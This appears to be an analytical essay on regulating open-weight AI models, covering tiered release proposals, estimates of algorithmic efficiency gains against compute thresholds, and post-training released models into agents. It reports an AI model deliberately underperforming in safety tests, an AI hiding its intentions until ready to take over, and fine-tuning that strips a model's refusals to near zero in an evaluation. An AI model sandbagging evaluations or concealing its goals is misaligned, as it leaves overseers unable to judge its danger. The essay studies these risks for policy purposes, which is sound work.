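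The phrase "don't have dangerous capabilities" is a bigger problem for anyone relying on Anthropic's position. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that expectation is right, the best open models will no longer fit Anthropic's description of a public good by about the middle of 2027, though smaller ones may still fit it.

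### Who decides what is safe enough

At present each developer runs its own tests and sets its own pass mark. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested the model by fine-tuning it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was no more dangerous than other existing models. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

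The three work at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. *Beyond the Binary* sets out their fuller plan for replacing this arrangement. Government AI safety institutes would be the main judges of a model's safety, and would set risk thresholds and test each model against specific threat scenarios. The British institute's safety cases are one template for presenting the evidence.

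The institutes would work with specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and critical infrastructure. To show why specialists are needed, the Centre cites two reports on biological misuse. The National Academies of Sciences studied specialised biological design tools and found that they couldn't yet produce a pandemic pathogen by themselves. RAND studied general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Both institutions concluded that making a weapon still took considerable expertise, but a regulator who read only one report might choose a quite different policy depending on which it was. The Centre suggests copying the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific board regularly reviews new technology. Governments could also pair the institutes with intelligence and biosecurity agencies, which can design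 tests around classified information.

The assessment would lead to one of four outcomes:

1. Anyone may download the model. The Centre expects this to remain appropriate for most systems.
2. Only vetted researchers may download it. This is for frontier models that exceed the safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already work in this way.
3. Researchers may use and test the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that never gives them the weights.
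4. The developer doesn't release it at all.

Vetted downloads look like the framework's weak point. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked even though only approved researchers were supposed to have it. One careless or disloyal researcher can turn a restricted release into an open one, and the restricted models would be the dangerous ones. The sandbox avoids this by keeping the weights on the developer's servers, but a model kept there is still closed, even if outsiders get generous access. So only the framework's lowest tier is truly open, and the rest of the plan would mostly make the closed tier more useful to outsiders.

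The framework also has no pass mark yet, and a company that tried to build its own version has the same gap. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes releasing a model in stages: a few users get access through an interface, then everyone gets monitored access, perhaps with fine-tuning on the company's servers, and finally the weights are released. The company says it hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. For its own open model, Inkling, it asked whether a release would add material risk beyond existing open models, and found that it wouldn't, including in tests after adversarial fine-tuning. That comparison uses the moving baseline that Bengio and colleagues warned about. An outside institute with fixed thresholds would be an improvement, provided it measured danger in absolute terms and not against last year's open models.

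A similar scheme is under discussion in China, which matters because Amodei says testing has to be global to work. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers at a roundtable of China's Supreme People's Court. Basic open-source technology would need only registration, frontier technology would face a security assessment and export controls, and core technology bearing on national security would in principle stay closed. The proposal is not law, but it weakens the argument that any Western limit on open models is pointless because China will publish everything.

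### Waiting for the first small disaster

Alexander thinks the open tier probably won't last, but he would still leave it alone. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly once a small one has happened. He therefore thinks political effort on prevention is worthwhile only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

Takeover by a superintelligence passes that test, because a clever adversary hides its intentions until it is ready, but criminal hacking with open models doesn't. He predicts that the hacking will do billions of dollars in damage, and that everyone will then panic and ban open weights. He argues much the same about biological attacks. AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and an anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one would be enough to set off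 the ban.

Alexander names the best counterargument himself: biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may try one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. A rough calculation suggests this is a serious worry. Going from 2 to 1,000 takes about nine doublings. If AI-assisted attempts occur at random at a rate of *r* per year, and the nine doublings take *T* years, the chance of getting no warning is

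$$P = e^{-rT}$$

Suppose there is one attempt every two years. If effectiveness doubles every four months, *T* is three years and the chance of no warning is 22%. If it doubles every month, *T* is nine months and the chance is 69%. The inputs are invented, but the result depends heavily on the speed of progress, and few people now expect progress to be slow. Alexander replies that attacks would become more frequent as they became more deadly, and that the hacking alone would probably get people's attention. The second reply is better because a wave of hacking doesn't depend on a handful of would-be poisoners.

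A ban after the first disaster would also come too late for every model already released, including the one that caused it. Alexander's plan works only if the weights already public by then can't be developed into something that causes a large disaster. He doesn't argue for this assumption directly.

He comes closest to answering the objection in a footnote. He writes that in 2016 he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone who had one could be their own frontier laboratory. In practice, he says, a frontier model takes enormous compute, and people with open weights can use the model but can't improve on it. Taken literally, that last claim is wrong, as the reasoning upgrade to Llama 3 405B shows. He needs the narrower claim that nobody without a leading company's compute can turn an open model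 into a better one than the leading companies have. Amodei agrees with this, writing in his August post that open weights shift power towards whoever owns the most chips, which is roughly the frontier companies. The narrower claim is a good answer to the fear that open models will catch up, but it doesn't address the harm an open model could do even if it stays behind.

Alexander writes that most AI safety organisations have been "quietly neutral" on open weights, and he knows of none that makes opposing them a centrepiece of its activism. He adds that a few have proposed policies under which open models couldn't exist, but they treat this as collateral damage. His account matches most of the plans in the previous section, though "neutral" is too mild for MIRI's 2024 submission.

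### What would prove the defenders wrong

Amodei and the Centre both assume that testers can detect a dangerous capability before release. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) give this some support. Their best guess is that the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk are audits with full access to a model and careful selection of training data. Alexander's argument requires a weaker assumption, that the danger becomes apparent on a small scale after release.

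The testing assumption would be defeated by cases in which a competent institute passes a model after fine-tuning it and trying hard to make it dangerous, and a year later outsiders cheaply give the same weights the ability the institute was looking for. Llama 3 405B is a mild precedent, since it gained reasoning rather than a specifically dangerous skill. A regulator could respond to one bad case by demanding a wider margin of safety, but after several, in models that had failed the dangerous tasks by a long way, it would be hard to say what margin was wide enough. Proof that models were deliberately underperforming in tests would also undermine the assumption, because a low score would no longer mean that a model was weak.

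All three views also depend on closed developers staying ahead. Alexander expects the six-month lead to last, as it has for several years. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the British institute estimated the lead in cyber abilities at four to seven months. Amodei is less confident that the lead will last without intervention, which is why he wants controls on chips and distillation. The Centre's argument also depends on this lead, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already public. Its example is from 2025, when Anthropic flagged a possible weapons risk in Claude Opus 4 while DeepSeek's open R1 scored higher on general benchmarks.

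If the lag shrank with each generation on dangerous tasks, and not only on popular benchmarks, that would undermine this assumption. An open model that reached a dangerous ability first would refute it.

The lead can also persist but be too short, because it has to cover the time needed to notice a danger in a closed model and then build a defence. Six months is often enough to write a patch for a software flaw, though many organisations are slow to install one. Amodei expects a defence against a pandemic virus to take several years even in the best case. If he is right, an open tier that includes models with real biological knowledge has to rely on the tests alone, because open models would catch up years before the defence was ready.

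## How better algorithms push capability below a compute threshold

Unlike a test of one model at one time, a compute threshold also covers models that people train years later with better methods. An open tier capped at 10^24 FLOP could therefore become dangerous without anybody breaking the rule. How soon depends on the rate of catch-up algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. MIRI's draft agreement assumed that this compute falls to a third each year, which researchers write as 3x. By the end of 2025, someone who helped write the draft had published an estimate many times higher.

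### Where the savings come from

To compare two training methods, researchers measure how much compute each one needs to reach the same result. The ratio is the compute-equivalent gain:

$$G = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

If G is 3, the new method produces an equally good model for a third of the compute.

Some gains come from architecture. The largest by far came when the transformer replaced the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token after another. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, came later. Another gain came from training. Until 2022, developers built models with too many parameters and trained them on too little text. Chinchilla scaling corrected this by changing only the ratio between the two.

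Better data has probably saved more compute than better model design, at least in small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models with combinations of these, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers were scraping the whole web and filtering it with a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

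Patel and Han argue that work on architecture mattered mainly because it made larger runs possible, since big models tend to become unstable or run out of memory. They also suspect that careful data filtering helps small models most, because a large model can absorb more mediocre text. If they are right, someone training under a low compute cap gets the full benefit of better data and loses little by lacking the techniques that keep very large runs stable.

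Post-training adds further gains, but most estimates measure them poorly because developers seldom publish how much compute post-training takes. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, collected the available figures in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Early reasoning models were roughly ten times as efficient as their predecessors on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as a 5x to 30x increase in training compute would.

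### Catching up and moving ahead

Developers who are catching up know that a capability is possible, may know roughly how the first developer reached it, and can often train on the first model's outputs. Progress at the frontier instead means the improvement that better algorithms bring to the best model anyone can build with a given amount of compute. This is harder to measure because it requires estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. Nobody trains the older-style model needed for that comparison, so researchers extrapolate from small ones.

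Distillation can put much of the largest model's ability into a model trained with far less compute. But if that largest model took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation doesn't give someone with 10^25 FLOP a better model than that one.

For a fixed threshold meant to prevent absolute harm, the relevant rate is catch-up progress. A high rate doesn't mean that the open tier is gaining on the closed one.

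### Estimates from 3x to 60x

The 3x figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pre-training. Epoch AI reports that a later calculation with updated data gave a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x, so the often-repeated 3x is only a rough estimate.

MIRI's higher estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. His method was simple:

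1. He took models from 2023 to 2025 and paired Epoch AI's estimate of each one's training compute with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.
2. For a given score, say 30, he found the first model that reached it, and then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before.
3. He drew a best-fit line through those models, with the date on one axis and the logarithm of compute on the other. If compute falls by *s* powers of ten a year, the yearly rate is 10^*s*.
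4. He repeated this at every fifth point on the index and combined the slopes.

The median slope was 1.21, or 16x a year. Scher also calculated an average using weights he chose by judgement, which gave 1.76, or about 60x a year. His overall guess for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba are an example of such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with roughly a tenth of the compute, which works out to a reduction of about 40x a year. The newer model took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which put it below MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, while the older one was well above it.

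Scher's method is easy to criticise, and a commenter on his post quickly did so. The estimated yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score ranges from about 2x to about 30,000x, depending on the score, and each estimate is based on two to eight models. The 30,000x figure is for a score of 45, which xAI's Grok 3 reached first with an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. The difference arose because Grok 3 used more compute than it needed, not because algorithms improved tenfold in a week.

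The commenter suspected that the whole result came from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which both used a lot of compute for their ability. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x, and the commenter withdrew that objection. The median is the better number to use because a single unusual model can't move it much.

Other objections still apply after the rerun. Developers are more likely to have tuned newer models for benchmarks, and newer training data is more likely to contain the benchmark questions. Reasoning models also do much of their computation while answering, which training compute doesn't include. Qwen3-30B-A3B was more expensive to run than the larger model it beat because it generates many more tokens. Scher doesn't think this extra cost matters much for dangerous uses. He points to a study in which language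 models produced working software exploits for about $24 each, a price that would deter few attackers.

Other researchers get figures between these extremes. Ho and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with a broader set of benchmarks and got 6x from their main method, 10x from a version of Scher's, and 20x from a standard regression. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker got 3x in the same year. Anson Ho's own best guess in 2026, including post-training, was 10x, though he suggested it could easily change.

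### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a capability first takes C₀ FLOP, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it takes C₀ / *r*^t. Setting this equal to a threshold *T* and solving for *t* gives the time until the capability fits under the threshold:

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/T)}{\ln r}$$

If a capability first took 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is 10^24, the compute it needs must fall by a factor of 100 to reach the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, that takes ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.6 / 1.10 ≈ 4.2 years.

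| Estimate | Yearly rate | Range given | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (pre-training) | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | 4.2 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3x | 2x to 40x | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (main method) | 6x | 2x to 50x | 2.6 |
| Anson Ho's guess, 2026 | 10x | 2x to 50x | 2.0 |
| Scher's guess, 2025 | 20x | 2x to 200x | 1.5 |
| Scher's weighted average, 2025 | 60x | none | 1.1 |

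A capability that first took 10^25 FLOP would fall below the threshold in half the time. The wait *t* depends on the logarithm of the rate *r*, so large disagreements about *r* lead to only moderate ones about *t*. Raising *r* from 3x to 60x, a twentyfold difference, shortens the wait by a factor of less than four. Even so, Scher's range runs from about 10 months to 6.6 years. A regulator could plan around 6.6 years, but most legislation takes longer than 10 months to pass.

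The formula treats *r* as constant, but it probably isn't. If the first model to reach a capability was trained as inefficiently as Grok 3, the compute requirement drops steeply at first and more slowly afterwards. The formula's result also applies to the developers with the best methods, who may not be the ones releasing open models.

### A forecast that came due

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 65.9 on the index. Scher predicted that a year later somebody would reach a score of 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall. The commenter who had criticised him predicted about 3 × 10^23, a fall of nearly 13-fold, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Their predictions were much closer than their argument suggested, although the commenter thought the index would overstate real progress.

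The closest evidence came three weeks before the deadline and concerns pre-training, not the index. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a run of 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP by Magic, a small American company that builds coding models. Magic tested how well its model predicted text it hadn't seen, and compared it with the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro (the model before any post-training), which took 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP. The two models did equally well on private code, DeepSeek's did very slightly better on research papers, and Magic's did better on worked mathematics problems. Magic puts the saving at about 50x and the cost of its run at about half a million dollars.

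For pre-training, both forecasts look reasonable and perhaps cautious. One run was smaller than either forecast predicted, yet it roughly matched a later DeepSeek model that took two and a half times as much compute as V3.2-Exp.

The finished models were further apart. After a short round of reinforcement learning, Magic's model solved 31% of a set of hard competition problems, against 65% for V4 Pro. A larger Magic model, trained with 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP, solved 72%. A crude interpolation between the two Magic models suggests that matching V4 Pro would take about 10^24 FLOP, roughly 9x less compute than V4 Pro used, rather than 50x less. This understates what Magic's methods can do, since DeepSeek presumably used far more reinforcement learning. Still, the results show that models equally good at predicting text can differ in how well they solve problems, which is what the original forecast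 was about.

### Gains that need a large run

The strongest reason to think that thresholds last longer is that the compute-equivalent gain from the most important algorithmic improvements grows with the size of the run, as Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). In their experiments, the transformer beat the LSTM by about 6x at 10^15 FLOP and about 28x at 10^17. Chinchilla scaling makes almost no difference at 10^20 FLOP but is worth 10x or more in the largest runs.

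Yearly rates of algorithmic progress are misleading when an algorithm's advantage grows with scale. Suppose developers adopted the transformer in 2018, discovered nothing else, and trained bigger models every year. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow with each run, so comparing new models with old methods would show algorithmic progress every year, even though the algorithms had stopped changing.

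Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows how correcting for scale changes the estimated total gain from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues get a total gain of 21,400x from 2017 to 2025 when they follow the growth in the size of training runs. That is about 3.5x a year, close to the familiar figure. For someone who trained at 10^18 FLOP throughout, they get 155x, or about 1.9x a year. Most of that gain came from the switch to the transformer. If the switch was worth at least the 28x measured at 10^17 FLOP, everything else contributed at most 5.5x over the eight years, or about 24% a year.

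Patel and Han ran a quite different experiment and also found a gain of about 24% a year from better models, or 3.7x over six years. Multiplying that by their 12x gain from better data gives 44x in total, or 1.9x a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a capability would fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in about seven years.

Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would be more effective than MIRI supposed, and would therefore reduce the need to ban and monitor research, the most intrusive part of MIRI's agreement. This argument has some merit, because if a laboratory working at 10^26 FLOP discovers a method that depends heavily on scale, the method may do very little for someone who has to stay under 10^24 FLOP.

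But 10^18 FLOP is a million times smaller than 10^24. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so a 10^24 run is already large enough to get most of the benefit from the transformer and a good part of the benefit from Chinchilla scaling. A cap would stop developers from getting more out of these methods by scaling up, but they would keep the benefits they already have. Epoch AI also points out that Gundlach and colleagues measured runs of at most 10^18 FLOP and projected the results to 10^23, a hundred thousand times larger.

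In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks the distortion is small when companies measure their own progress. He guesses they compare each new model with the previous year's methods, not with methods from 2017. In his hypothetical example, a company that triples its compute in a year calculates a gain of about 3x, but would have calculated 2.5x if it had tested the new methods at the old scale. The distortion builds up over many years of growth, so it affects long historical averages like Ho's much more than Scher's comparison of actual models two years apart.

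Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, although nobody has measured this cleanly. A model can improve this way only if it sometimes succeeds, and one that is too weak never does. Forethought cites work in which small models levelled off far below larger ones. If that holds generally, reasoning training achieves little below a certain scale. That scale is evidently below 10^24 FLOP, because Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained with less compute than that and is a reasoning model.

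### What the headline rates measure

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that people treat several unrelated numbers as confirming one another. Epoch AI's 3x is for training compute, and he thinks it is mostly the scale illusion. Gundlach's 3x is for the cost of running models, which falls largely because developers distil large models into small ones. Amodei's guess of 4x a year seems to include work that keeps ever larger clusters of chips busy. Byrnes doesn't believe the gain of about 16,000x that this rate would produce over seven years.

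Byrnes estimates that changes to the core algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, have improved compute efficiency by less than 10x in total, or around 30% a year. He says he has never trained a language model and wrote the piece quickly, but his figure is close to the 24% that follows from both sets of experiments.

He checks it against nanochat, a small open-source project that reproduces the performance of GPT-2. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, a fall of about 600x in seven years. Byrnes suggests this split:

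$$6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8 = 600$$

Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 in the cost reduction, better learning algorithms for 5, software that uses the hardware better for 2.5, and better data for 8. The split is a guess, but it shows how much a cost figure can mislead someone writing a rule in FLOP. Cheaper hardware and better use of it save money without reducing the number of operations. Only better algorithms and better data reduce the compute a capability needs and so move it toward falling below a compute threshold. Their combined effect is 40x in seven years, or 1.7x a year.

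The low estimates, just under 2x a year, all describe small models and cover only pre-training. The high estimates describe finished models near the size that a threshold would regulate, and they include post-training and distillation. The high estimates are therefore the relevant ones for a 10^24 FLOP threshold, though their data is worse. Scher, his critic and Anson Ho disagreed about method but all made central guesses between 10x and 20x a year. At those rates, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^24 after one and a half to two years. That seems the most sensible basis for planning. Someone who expects it to take four years has to assume that post-training adds almost nothing.

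### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI released unusually direct evidence about pre-training in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of the company's base models, which measures how badly they predict unseen text. For a text of *n* tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction, and perplexity is another way of writing the same quantity.

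Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose by 2% a year before the change and by 17% a year after it.

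The chart plots loss against release date rather than compute, so the sevenfold acceleration could reflect larger training runs as well as better algorithms. LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests an explanation that fits the dates. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026, which let it apply two years of accumulated research at once and use previously unusable computing capacity. If so, the break in the line partly reflects a backlog being cleared, and the rate since February won't last. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that the test dataset is small, and that a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may have affected the early scores.

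The flat part of the loss curve is more useful to anyone setting a threshold. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149, respectively, on a general capability index.

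Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and Lorica reports the company's concern that a limit on pre-training would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning. A compute threshold that counted only the first training run would have the same effect, but California's also counts the developer's later training.

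Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much open-weight reasoning models would keep improving without progress in pre-training by comparing ones whose base models predict text equally well. Their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the past pattern held, a perfectly enforced freeze on the quality of open base models would therefore slow the open tier by about half. Ivanov warns that the pattern might not hold, because developers would put more effort into whatever the freeze did not restrict.

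### Do one company's gains reach the open tier?

Companies try to keep their better algorithms from spreading to other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The stated reason was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI published its losses but not the methods that lowered them. A fast rate of improvement inside one of these companies is therefore not necessarily the rate for everyone else, and it would be a mistake to put a figure from OpenAI's curve into the threshold formula.

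Open developers nevertheless reach similar results fairly soon. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. That short lag is poor evidence about small training runs, though, because Kimi K2, an earlier model in the series, already took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have kept it out of the open tier.

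Magic is more relevant because it worked with little compute. Between late 2024 and September 2026 it made its own pre-training about 500 times more efficient, through what it describes as tens of changes to architecture, training and data. Much of that gain came from a newcomer catching up after a weak start. But Magic ended well ahead of the open models it compared itself with, and the compute needed to find such improvements can differ from the compute needed to use them. Magic hasn't published the recipe. If it or a similar company released the smaller model's weights, the open tier would gain a base model about as good as DeepSeek V4 Pro's, trained with a sixth of the permitted compute.

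Patel and Han's experiment gives a minimum estimate of efficiency gains without relying on leaks or on companies like Magic. They used only public recipes and text collections, which together cut the compute needed to train a small model by 44x in six years. Banning open weights above some size would have left most of those gains in place.

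## Turning a released model into an agent by further training

After pre-training, a model only continues the text it is given. An agent has to issue commands in an exact format, read the results, and keep working on a task for perhaps two hundred rounds without losing track of it. A model learns very little of this from web pages, so developers teach it these skills in post-training. Anyone who downloads a base model can do the same.

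Further training usually starts with imitation, and reinforcement learning often follows. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) had the open model Kimi K2 attempt tasks from a public set of about 2,400 real software problems, kept the attempts that worked, and fine-tuned two other open models to copy them. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a much larger mixture of about 430,000 recorded attempts, most of them by the Chinese model GLM-5.2, covering software, command-line work, web search and general office tasks.

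### What the starting point saves

The full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, according to DeepSeek's report, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). In January 2025 DeepSeek turned V3 into the reasoning model R1, and an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists what that cost.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Full training of DeepSeek-V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
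| R1-Zero, a trial model trained by reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The last three rows add up to 147,000 hours and $294,000, so somebody who starts from V3's published weights pays about 5% of the total:

$$\frac{147}{2788 + 147} \approx 5\%$$

The table leaves out salaries, failed experiments, and the trial runs that DeepSeek did on a smaller model with older chips. Those costs fall mainly on whoever develops a method first. After DeepSeek described its method, the DeepScaleR project improved one of the company's small reasoning models with 3,800 chip-hours, or about $4,500, according to a cost comparison in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026).

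R1 could reason at length but was a weak agent, and agentic training tends to take more compute because every practice attempt involves many rounds of tool use. Even R1's training took 147,000 H800 hours, or between 0.5 and 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran at 10% to 30% of their top speed. MIRI's proposed limit for further training falls within that range.

### Small models that repair software

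The most common test of open agents is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. The agent gets the code and a description of the fault, and must write a change that passes the project's own tests. The scores below, from *SWE-TRACE* (2026) and *daVinci-Env* (2026), are percentages of problems solved.

| Starting model | Above 10^24 FLOP? | Further training | Score |
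|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Yes | None | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Yes | Imitation of successful attempts, 2025 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | Large set of practice environments, 2026 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | Large set of practice environments, 2026 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | No | Imitation and reinforcement learning, 2026 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | No | Imitation and reinforcement learning, 2026 | 63.5 |
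| o3, closed, April 2025 | | By OpenAI | 58.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, closed, November 2025 | | By Google | 74.2 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B is the most relevant row for a compute threshold because it would have qualified for an open tier capped at 10^24 FLOP. A year after o3's release, outside researchers had trained it to beat o3 on this test. When they also let it use extra compute to choose between possible solutions, it reached 71.2. Google's model was still ahead, and so was GPT-5, which scored over 70% according to *ORACLE-SWE* (2026). A model in the open tier thus became about as good at this job as the best closed models had recently been, although the tier didn't catch up.

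The two Qwen3 models make an awkward pair for anyone who wants to regulate by FLOP. Alibaba trained both on about 36 trillion tokens, and the 6ND rule gives the smaller one

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.6 \times 10^{13}) \approx 8.6 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

and the larger one about 6.5 × 10^23, because it uses only some 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Even on the higher estimate that Scher used, 7.8 × 10^23, the larger model took less compute than the smaller one. Yet after similar further training it scored 25 points higher.

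The older Qwen2.5 models show how much a model can improve after its weights are released. Alibaba published the 32-billion-parameter versions in autumn 2024. One team's agent built on them scored 34.4 in 2025, another's scored 40.2, and by March 2026 the best result in the comparison was 62.4. Alibaba had already finished pre-training, and the gains came from better practice tasks and training methods. A tester in 2024 who saw a score near 9 and allowed for it to quadruple would still have set the safety margin too low.

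I would treat some of these scores with caution. The 9.0 probably understates the untrained model's ability because the test used very simple agent software. Even gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had trained extensively to use tools, scored only 26.0 with it. The benchmark is also old enough that its problems may have entered training data, which is one reason *ORACLE-SWE* adds newer tests. Repairing code is unusually convenient work for an agent when it has a test suite to check against, so I would not infer from these scores that a 30-billion-parameter model can run a business or a laboratory.

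### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how capable an attacker could make it through further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without lowering its general test scores. Then they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. The model could browse the web in the biology training, and the hacking training used 264 puzzles from security competitions.

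They compared the result with o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On a set of outside biology tests, the two scored about the same. In hacking, the extra training made a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3. On simulated company networks, no model succeeded without hints.

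OpenAI's extensive agentic training of gpt-oss explains the lack of progress in hacking, since it left less for an attacker to add. Most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools, and gave up on promising approaches. The study therefore measures how much mid-2025 methods could add to a model that its developer had already trained thoroughly. The Qwen2.5 results show that a raw base model has much more room for improvement, and later agent training has worked on the weaknesses that held gpt-oss back.

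Wallace and colleagues list other reasons they may have underestimated how capable the model could become, including small training sets, simple tools, and not restoring the biology material OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. They also left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, partly because they thought a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to improve the necessary agentic abilities much. That assumption was reasonable for gpt-oss but would be a poor one for open models in general.

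They judged that this release added little risk, but warned that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace, and that a series of small steps could also lead there. Defining an open tier by model size would not prevent this.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

How far a released model can go depends partly on a dispute about what reinforcement learning does. A score on a single attempt mixes up whether a model can solve a problem at all with how reliably it does so. Researchers separate the two by giving the model *k* attempts and counting a success if any of them works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

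$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training that raises its success rate on a single attempt to 60% will look like a very large improvement, though the model could already solve the problem occasionally.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues used this test and concluded that the gain was in reliability. The base model could already sometimes produce the solutions that the trained model wrote, and the range of solvable problems often narrowed as training went on. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation was different, because the student model could learn new ways of reasoning from its teacher.

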